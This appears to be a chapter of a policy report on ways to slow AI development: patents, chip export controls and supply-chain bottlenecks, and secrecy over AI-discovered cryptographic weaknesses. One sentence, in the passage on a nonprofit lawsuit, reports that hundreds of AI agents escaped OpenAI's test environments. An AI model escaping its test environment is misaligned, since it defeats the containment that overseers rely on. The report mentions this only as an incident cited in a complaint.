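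Google was cautious about releasing models but much less so about building them. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model with about three times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Google did use some of the time before release for safety work, such as training LaMDA to avoid harmful and unsupported answers. But for the public, its caution mostly meant a delay of a year or two, and OpenAI decided when that delay ended. Restraint by a leading company achieves less when the company has already published the method its rivals need.

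### Other people's AI patents

Companies and universities are collecting AI patents much faster than they are suing over them. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started—But It's Coming Fast* (2026), by the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen, counts more than 32,000 American patents granted in 2025 in the main class for machine learning, up from 426 in 2008. Patent owners filed only 53 lawsuits over such patents that year. Nearly all the cases that had finished in the trial courts ended in a settlement, a voluntary dismissal or a finding that the patent was invalid. Cohen expects many more suits, because smartphone litigation also took several years to arrive.

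Patent holders have already sued frontier AI developers. The University of Tennessee's foundation is seeking damages and an order that would stop Anthropic from infringing two neural-network patents. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports a suit against OpenAI over five patents owned by a company called Many Worlds. *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reports that MIT has sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once since May, and that the latest suit concerns a chip design used in Microsoft's data centres.

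Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company sued Anthropic in November 2026 over patents on attention. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic*, a post that ChatGPT wrote largely from the complaints, adds that the company also sued OpenAI and that its patent applications date from 2015 and 2016. Those applications predate Google's paper, so a court that read the patents broadly could give an unknown company more power over the transformer than Google has used. But researchers had published work on attention by 2015, and the company still has to prove that its claims describe what modern models do.

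These plaintiffs generally seem to want payment. A royalty might slow a small developer a little, as Wright-Martin's demands probably did in aviation, but OpenAI could pay it and continue its work.

### Could a patent stop a dangerous method?

A cautious laboratory might discover a training method that makes models much more capable, judge it too dangerous, and patent it to refuse everyone a licence. The best argument for doing this is that a patent, unlike a secret, binds rivals who discover the method on their own.

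The laboratory would first have to get a valid patent. American law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, and courts often reject software patents for this reason. *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* (Crouch, 2025) describes Recentive v. Fox, an April 2025 case in which the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data isn't patentable. The court left room for patents that improve the models themselves. In September 2025 a panel at the patent office went further in that direction and accepted that a new way of training a model wasn't merely an abstract idea, though it still left the application rejected as obvious. The office has since made the decision binding on its own judges, according to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*.

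Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) says the patent office now treats AI inventions more favorably than it has in years. But courts don't have to follow the office, and Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) warns that the Federal Circuit might disagree with it. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a California court dismissed a suit against OpenAI in May because the text-to-video patents at issue claimed an abstract idea. Dinsmore & Shohl's *Natural Language Processing Patent Invalidated As Subject Matter Ineligible* (2026) describes a language-processing patent that the Federal Circuit also rejected. But Fuga (2026), in *N.D. California*, reports that five patents on changing a speaker's accent survived a similar challenge. A method that improves the model itself has a better chance than most AI patents, so eligibility may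 not be the laboratory's biggest problem.

It would also need to find out who was using the method. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks in its newsletter, *New Eyes on AI*, how a patent owner could detect infringement in training that happens "behind closed doors". A court can make a company hand over its records during a lawsuit, but the owner needs some evidence to get that far. Anyone can examine the structure of an open-weight model, although its parameters reveal much less about how the developer trained it. Patents therefore threaten open developers most and give closed developers another reason to be secretive.

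Patents are slow compared with AI. Google got its first transformer patent 29 months after its first filing, and the Canadian version took more than five years from its filing in Canada (Google, 2023). Another Google application, filed in July 2023, had received only a first rejection by April 2026 (Prosecution Insights, *Memory Efficient Sequence Generation Neural Networks*, 2026). Applicants can pay for an American decision within about a year, but a lawsuit may take several more. According to Potter Clarkson's *Google defends its AI chips in $7 billion trial*, Singular Computing sued Google over AI chips in December 2019 and the case was still in court in January 2024, by which time the patent office had found most of the claims invalid. Goldstein and Salib estimate that followers are about six months behind the AI frontier, so followers could be using a better method before a lawsuit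 over the first one reached court.

Rivals could learn how the method works from the patent application. Patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after the first filing. Canada made Google's application public on 29 November 2018, eleven months before Google had an American patent to enforce. An applicant can ask the US office to keep an application private until it grants the patent, but only by giving up most foreign patents. The US government can also order an application kept secret for national security, but it withholds the patent while the order lasts, so the owner can't sue anyone for infringement.

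Even a laboratory that won in court might not be able to stop the infringer. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in eBay v. MercExchange, a patent owner who wants a court order against an infringer has to show that money can't repair the harm, that the hardship to each side favors an order, and that an order wouldn't damage the public interest. Owners that sell no products usually find this difficult, but in 2007 a Texas court granted such an order to an Australian public research agency over a wireless networking patent. A laboratory that had refused every offer to license its patent could argue that no royalty would make up for a catastrophe. The judge would then have to decide how dangerous the method was, while the defendant's customers objected to losing a service they used every day.

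A patent owner that sells AI models is more likely to win an injunction than a nonprofit with no products, which may get only money. But selling models also lets rivals countersue over those products, a risk the nonprofit doesn't face.

A private patent owner could not stop the US government from using an AI method. Federal law lets the government and its contractors use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for reasonable compensation. A military AI project could therefore read the patent, use the method and pay for it later.

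A foreign developer wouldn't have to pay a laboratory for using its method unless the laboratory held a patent in the developer's country. In many countries, a patent owner that refuses to use an invention or license it may face a compulsory licence. An American company might be able to avoid a US patent on a training method by training its model abroad, since the Federal Circuit held in 2003 that the ban on importing the products of a patented process covers physical goods but not information. Whether a trained model counts as information is an open question.

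Finally, rivals could invent around the patent by processing text without attention. State-space models, for example, carry forward a compressed summary of the preceding text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. A broad patent might have led companies to invest more in such alternatives, and nobody knows whether they would have turned out worse than transformers.

### Proposals to patent AI in order to slow it

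The forum post *Patent Trolling to Save the World* proposes that altruistic inventors think of harmful but profitable technologies first, patent them and sue anyone who uses them. A nonprofit could buy the patents and pay for the lawsuits. One example is FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on existing chips. If an activist had patented it and kept it from companies, transformers would have cost more to run, AI would have been less profitable, and fewer people would have worked on it. The author, who admits to knowing little about patent law, adds that a U.S. patent matters more than most because so much of the industry is there.

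The author conceded that AI companies are secretive and could probably use a patented method without getting caught. A commenter objected that patents might lead laboratories to disclose useful ideas they would otherwise have kept private, and estimated that a patent owner would need hundreds of millions of dollars before the big laboratories paid attention. After reading the replies, the author gave up on the idea for AI but still thought it might work in other fields, such as farming.

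Another commenter suggested patenting many untested ideas, because American law doesn't require a working model. Skipping the research would avoid advancing the technology directly. But a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it work. Courts would probably reject a patent on a vague guess, and publishing a good idea in a patent would give every developer something useful to try.

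Buying existing patents seems more promising than filing new ones, because it reveals nothing new and the buyer doesn't have to wait for a grant. The University of Tennessee and the Texas company are both outside the industry and own patents they think frontier developers need. A safety group could buy patents like these and refuse to settle for money. It would still struggle to get a court order to stop developers from using the methods, and it could block only methods that were already published, which developers may be about to replace. The purchases would probably just make AI development more expensive, which would hurt small companies more than large ones.

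In *Science* in 2023, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed using intellectual property to enforce ethical rules without waiting for a legislature. Developers would release their models, code or data under a licence that forbids certain uses. The licence would be "copyleft", meaning anyone who builds on the material must pass on the same terms. Developers would also give their right to sue to a single trusted organization. It would work much like a patent troll, a company that makes no products and earns its money from patent lawsuits, but it would sue to enforce the ethical rules.

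A specialized enforcer would address a weakness of the Broad Institute's gene-editing licences, which depend on each patent owner to find violations and pay for lawsuits. It could build up expertise, treat companies leniently if they reported their own mistakes, and update the rules faster than a legislature could. But the rules would bind only people who used the licensed material, and a frontier developer with its own code and data may not need it. Developers also tend to avoid software with awkward conditions. Calvin and Leung recount that Facebook once tried to add a term to the licence for its popular React software, cancelling the licence of anyone who sued the company over patents, but dropped it after developers protested. The model would work best if the licensed material was so good that no developer could do without it, and safety-minded developers might not want to release anything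 that powerful.

Calvin and Leung suggest that patent pools could encourage ethical behavior among AI developers. For example, a pool might license its patents only to companies that accept certain safety tests. This would appeal to a small company afraid of lawsuits. Large developers rarely sue one another over patents, so the pool would have little to offer them unless its members were willing to sue.

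Campaigners can ask a court to restrain AI companies without a patent, so they don't have to invent or publish a dangerous method. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which seeks an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. It relies on a California business law and on incidents such as the escape of hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI's test environments in July. The nonprofits may well lose the case.

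## Advanced chips and the machines that make them

A developer may be able to use a patented method in secret, but it can't train a frontier model without many thousands of advanced chips. Most of them come from a short chain of companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs the most widely used AI processors. Since 2019 the US government has used this chain to restrict China's access to AI chips, while the world's total supply has grown very quickly.

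### Why each company is hard to replace

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. An EUV machine makes its light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin with a laser every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML has 100 percent of the EUV market because nobody else has built an EUV machine that works in a factory. A competitor would also have to match its specialized suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

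TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025. Samsung and Intel have EUV machines too, so TSMC's advantage lies mainly in running a very long manufacturing process with few defects. Low defect rates matter most for AI processors because their chips are large. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. At a hypothetical 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14 percent of chips measuring 6.65 square centimetres would work, compared with 30 percent of chips measuring 4. The research group Epoch AI thinks this is why the Chinese company Huawei made its newest processors from chips of about 4 square centimetres instead of 6.65.

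Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its processors are fast, and programmers have spent years writing code for its software platform, CUDA, which is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and that Google's and Amazon's chips supplied much of the rest.

Nvidia's position is probably the weakest of the three. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's processors doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a processor that first shipped in 2022. Google's total is about a third of what Nvidia should ship in an average quarter this year. But TSMC also makes Google's processors, so a customer who leaves Nvidia for Google still depends on TSMC and ASML.

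### A near-monopoly that sells to everyone

Nvidia has had little reason to slow the race, because it profits from every competitor. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, explains that Nvidia grew by selling to anyone, without needing to know which customer would win. If two developers each buy more chips because they fear the other, Nvidia gets both orders. A supplier that held back chips from its least careful customer would lose the sale, and the customer might buy from Google instead.

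Compute supply has grown quickly under this near-monopoly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and drew more than 10 gigawatts of power. Total capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The amount that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

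That is slower than in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. But Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100, so the slowdown since then looks more like the end of an unusual boom than the effect of anyone's control.

These figures show that having a single supplier isn't enough to keep a technology slow. The near-monopoly may still have had an effect, since with several equal competitors, chips might have been cheaper and developers might have bought even more of them. Nvidia also doesn't seem to suffer much from Arrow's replacement effect. It says its new Rubin processors deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, even though they compete with its own older products.

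### The export controls, 2019–2026

A government can block sales that a company wants to make. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a list of companies that American firms may supply only with a licence. That year the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from sending an EUV machine to China. In 2020 the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC.

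In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain performance limits, along with equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips that stayed under the limits. The department tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them.

The controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It began requiring licences for the H20 chip in April and lifted that restriction in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. In November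 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, suspended for a year a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies.

The largest relaxation came in January 2026, when the bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The think tank IFP had argued that the decision on one such chip, the H200, mattered a great deal even though it wasn't Nvidia's newest. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation.

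In May the bureau reminded exporters that companies with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they are located. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, dates that requirement to November 2023. Chinese companies could still generally rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The rules tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that rents Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

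The US government wants to slow China's AI development, not AI in general. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

### How much compute China lost

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But nobody knows what China's share would have been without the controls, partly because American companies also had more money to spend.

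Sales of the H20 allow a rough estimate of the loss. Epoch AI's sales database lists about 963,000 H20s sold in 2024, with the combined computing speed of 144,000 H100s. At the database's prices of $12,000 for an H20 and $25,000 for an H100, the same money would have bought about 462,000 H100s. By this estimate, the limits left Chinese buyers with about 320,000 fewer H100-equivalents that year. The true loss was probably smaller, because Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to sell, and the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than its computing speed suggests.

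Smugglers made up for part of the loss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024, about half of the shortfall calculated above, and 480,000 in 2025. The total of about 660,000 would be a third of all China's AI compute, and three times the compute of all the H20s China bought legally before the April 2025 restriction.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports said had gone missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sold. The estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. Both depend heavily on guesses, particularly that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, so the combined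 estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The suspected diversions of chips to China are large. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

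Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a newer, higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They say that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be over 2 million H100-equivalents at the world's average power use per H100-equivalent in January 2026. Their figure includes chips smuggled in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's. They rely partly on trade statistics that also count ordinary servers, but the machines' average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many of them contained AI chips.

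Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

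### China's own chips

In the past year Huawei has become China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper. Epoch AI attributes this to the interruption in Nvidia's official exports. Two years ago, by Epoch AI's count, China legally received about one million Nvidia processors, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. Chinese buyers have since turned to Huawei, but it remains far behind Nvidia.

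| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI processors expected in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their compute in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best current process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's best processor is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at a common kind of AI arithmetic, so Epoch AI puts it about four years behind. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks.

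Memory limits Huawei's output more than processor factories do. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SemiAnalysis earlier forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could eventually make tens of millions of processor pieces a year for Huawei. Epoch AI's newer report is compatible with that forecast, because processors without enough memory are of limited use. Half of Huawei's expected 2026 output uses slower memory, and about a third uses foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

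The lack of EUV machines will matter more as China makes more memory. SMIC can print finer circuits with DUV machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects that before the end of the decade SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of the 5-nanometre process TSMC has used since 2020.

China has made some progress on lithography. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that it has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and adds that a Chinese EUV prototype has not yet made any chips. Chinese companies have done much better with equipment for other chipmaking steps, such as etching.

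In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt prototype of an EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company says 90 percent of the prototype is Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML needed about 250 watts to make EUV practical for factories, and a light source is only one part of the machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, the South Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that China publicizes such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

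### Training with less compute

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs far fewer calculations than a model that uses them all. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the training so that chips could keep calculating while data moved over the slow connections.

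The work on slow connections was probably a direct response to the controls. The rest of the work might have happened anyway, because every developer saves money by using less compute, and Google had worked on models that use only some of their parameters years earlier. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips. If the controls pushed Chinese researchers to find ways to use less compute, the controls may have slightly sped up the leaders too.

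### Did the controls buy time or build a competitor?

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a market they couldn't have won from Nvidia. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that this market may help Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, more than subsidies did. This would be the kind of displacement Kitch described.

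IFP replies that Chinese companies can't make enough chips to meet demand, because other controls deny them the equipment, and that the Chinese government will create customers for Huawei anyway by keeping American chips out. China's restrictions on the H20, after the United States had allowed its sale again, support the second point. China had also set targets for making its own chips in 2015, well before the main controls.

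Both sides are partly right, because controls on chips and equipment have different effects. Refusing to sell China finished processors gives Huawei customers and money, but the controls on lithography machines limit what it can make with that money. Together, the controls have probably delayed Chinese AI computing by several years while giving Chinese companies more reason to build a separate supply chain. If those companies succeed in the 2030s, the United States will lose most of its power to restrict them, much as its uranium purchases stopped mattering once the Soviet Union had its own mines.

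The controls seem to have had much less effect on AI models than on chips, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. Developers can learn from published methods, and much of the leaders' extra compute goes to serving customers rather than training. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller, or China might have led, but there's no good way to measure this.

### Did American developers use the time for safety?

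There is little sign that American developers slowed down in response. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record. Companies did safety research during this time, but nothing suggests they did more of it because China had fewer chips.

This is roughly what Gan's model would predict. The controls didn't remove any developer from the race. Even if they had removed a Chinese developer from a four-way race, the three American companies would still have competed with one another, and the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would have fallen only from 81 to 75 percent.

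Developers who wanted to cooperate during that time would also face a legal risk. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter competing companies from cooperating on safety, even when cooperation would benefit the public. An agreement to pause development could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Smuggling may also have made future safety measures harder to enforce. If countries ever agree to limit the compute used for training, inspectors will have to know where the chips are. Estimates of how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 differ by more than a factor of five.

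### Would several bottlenecks make it easier to slow down?

Some people who want AI development to slow down would like a different company to have a monopoly on each stage of the supply chain. One firm might make all the processors, another might train all the base models, and a third might adapt them for customers. No firm would have competitors to race at its own stage, and any of them could slow the whole industry if it became worried, whereas if one company owned every stage, any slowdown would depend on that company's judgment.

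Suppose there are five such firms, each with a 20 percent chance of being cautious enough to hold back. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would hold back would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With a single giant firm, it would be 20 percent.

A chain of monopolies can also reduce output without anybody intending it, because each adds its own profit margin to the price. Economists call this double marginalization. Suppose buyers want 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and production costs nothing. One integrated monopolist would charge 50 and sell 50 units. With a chain of three monopolists, the final price would be 87.5 and sales only 12.5 units. But companies can avoid much of this through long-term contracts, and the rapid growth in compute suggests that margins haven't held AI back very much.

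The argument's main weakness is that the firms' decisions wouldn't be independent. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia all earn more when developers buy more chips, so a boom that tempts one to ignore a danger will tempt the others too. Because the bottlenecks are so profitable, their owners can also spend heavily to oppose regulation. If a supplier did hold back, its customers would look for a replacement, as some already have by designing their own processors. Competition law is another obstacle, since authorities usually object more to mergers between competitors than to a company buying its supplier.

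A supplier far up the chain would also take years to slow AI. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has. If TSMC stopped too, developers would still have their existing chips, and IFP says that older generations of chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. Nvidia could slow AI sooner, but it is the easiest of the three to replace.

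Separate bottlenecks are probably more useful to governments than to a worried chief executive. The export controls worked as well as they did because officials had only a few companies to regulate, and a government could limit everyone's supply by regulating the same companies. It would need help from abroad because ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. The Dutch government agreed to keep EUV machines from China, but a limit on everyone would cost ASML far more sales and would also restrict the American companies that the controls have so far protected.

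## AI models and findings kept secret

An AI method or a mathematical discovery is harder to control than an ASML machine, because anyone who learns it can soon use it. A company that knew exactly how an ASML machine worked would still struggle to build one. Cryptography, the science of codes, has a well-known old example of a discovery kept secret and a very recent one.

### The codes that GCHQ kept to itself

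With a traditional cipher, two people have to share a secret key before exchanging messages. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical system in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line.

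GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, long after academics had found it for themselves. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with essentially the same method as Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA, which closely resembles Cocks's system. GCHQ's lead lasted between two and six years, depending on the step. The agency made little use of that time, partly because computers were still too slow. Its secrecy didn't discourage outsiders, who didn't know anyone was ahead of them.

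RSA also shows how a code could have a mathematical weakness. The public key contains a number made by multiplying two secret primes. If the primes are 3 and 11, the number is 33. To encrypt the number 4, a sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The key's owner decrypts it by raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The exponent 7 is private, but anyone who can find the two primes can work it out. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. A much faster way of factoring would break RSA however carefully engineers had programmed it, and they would have to replace it with a system based on different mathematics.

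### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers.

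The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

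Anthropic doesn't keep all such work secret. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic probably kept the December findings secret because they concern cryptography that is in use.

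The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They may have broken the same algorithm in the same way, attacked one algorithm by different methods, or found flaws in unrelated algorithms. If the findings are the same, exclusive control ended when the second company made the discovery, perhaps without either company knowing. Without the dates of the discoveries, outsiders can't work out how long the first company was the only one with the findings.

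Even if the findings don't overlap, two such discoveries within months suggest that other developers will make similar ones when their models are good enough. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google told the government about the same kind of progress, though to a lesser extent. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's work was less independent than that of GCHQ and the American academics, because both companies are in San Francisco, read the same papers and hire from the same small group of people.

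### The reported request for a pause

The government's first public warnings, on 2 December, were hard to reconcile. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws*, 2026). According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

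The New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (summarized in Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei also writes that the administration asked for a pause, and that it's unclear whether every company agreed. By his account, the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). It remains unsettled whether the agency asked for a pause, and in what terms.

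Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, argued against slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, to give others time to assess them and fix systems. But she writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories", and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

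Goldwasser is right that a pause can't prevent a rival's discovery, and GCHQ's experience supports her. A pause might still delay one if rivals would otherwise steal the work or if only a few developers have strong enough models. A delay of a few months would help while companies are replacing their cryptography, but defenders would know less about which systems to replace first. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have their own reasons to want to continue.

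### Measuring the lead

The secret needs to last until most organizations have switched to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI may need until the end of June 2027 to switch, almost seven months after their announcement, and slower organizations will need longer. Nobody knows when a rival will find the same weaknesses, but several groups have measured how quickly followers match the leading models in general.

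Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a broad set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends partly on when it is made.

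For cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that on 70 short tasks the best open-weight model in July matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from different cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model in October scored 160, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). By October the leading closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

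Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the testing group METR.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best model | 3 months |
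| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best American model | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

These figures may be too low, because companies often have a model for months before releasing it and, as Raschka notes, may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Test scores can also make followers look closer than they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different years on a single set of tests, because each test suits the models of its time.

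If rivals could find the December weaknesses as soon as their models matched the ones that found them, a lag of three to seven months might not be long enough for everyone to switch. The companies probably have some extra time because they used unreleased models, but some of their lead had already passed when they announced the discoveries. Switching next year also won't protect messages that an eavesdropper records today and decrypts once a method becomes available.

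### How rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models

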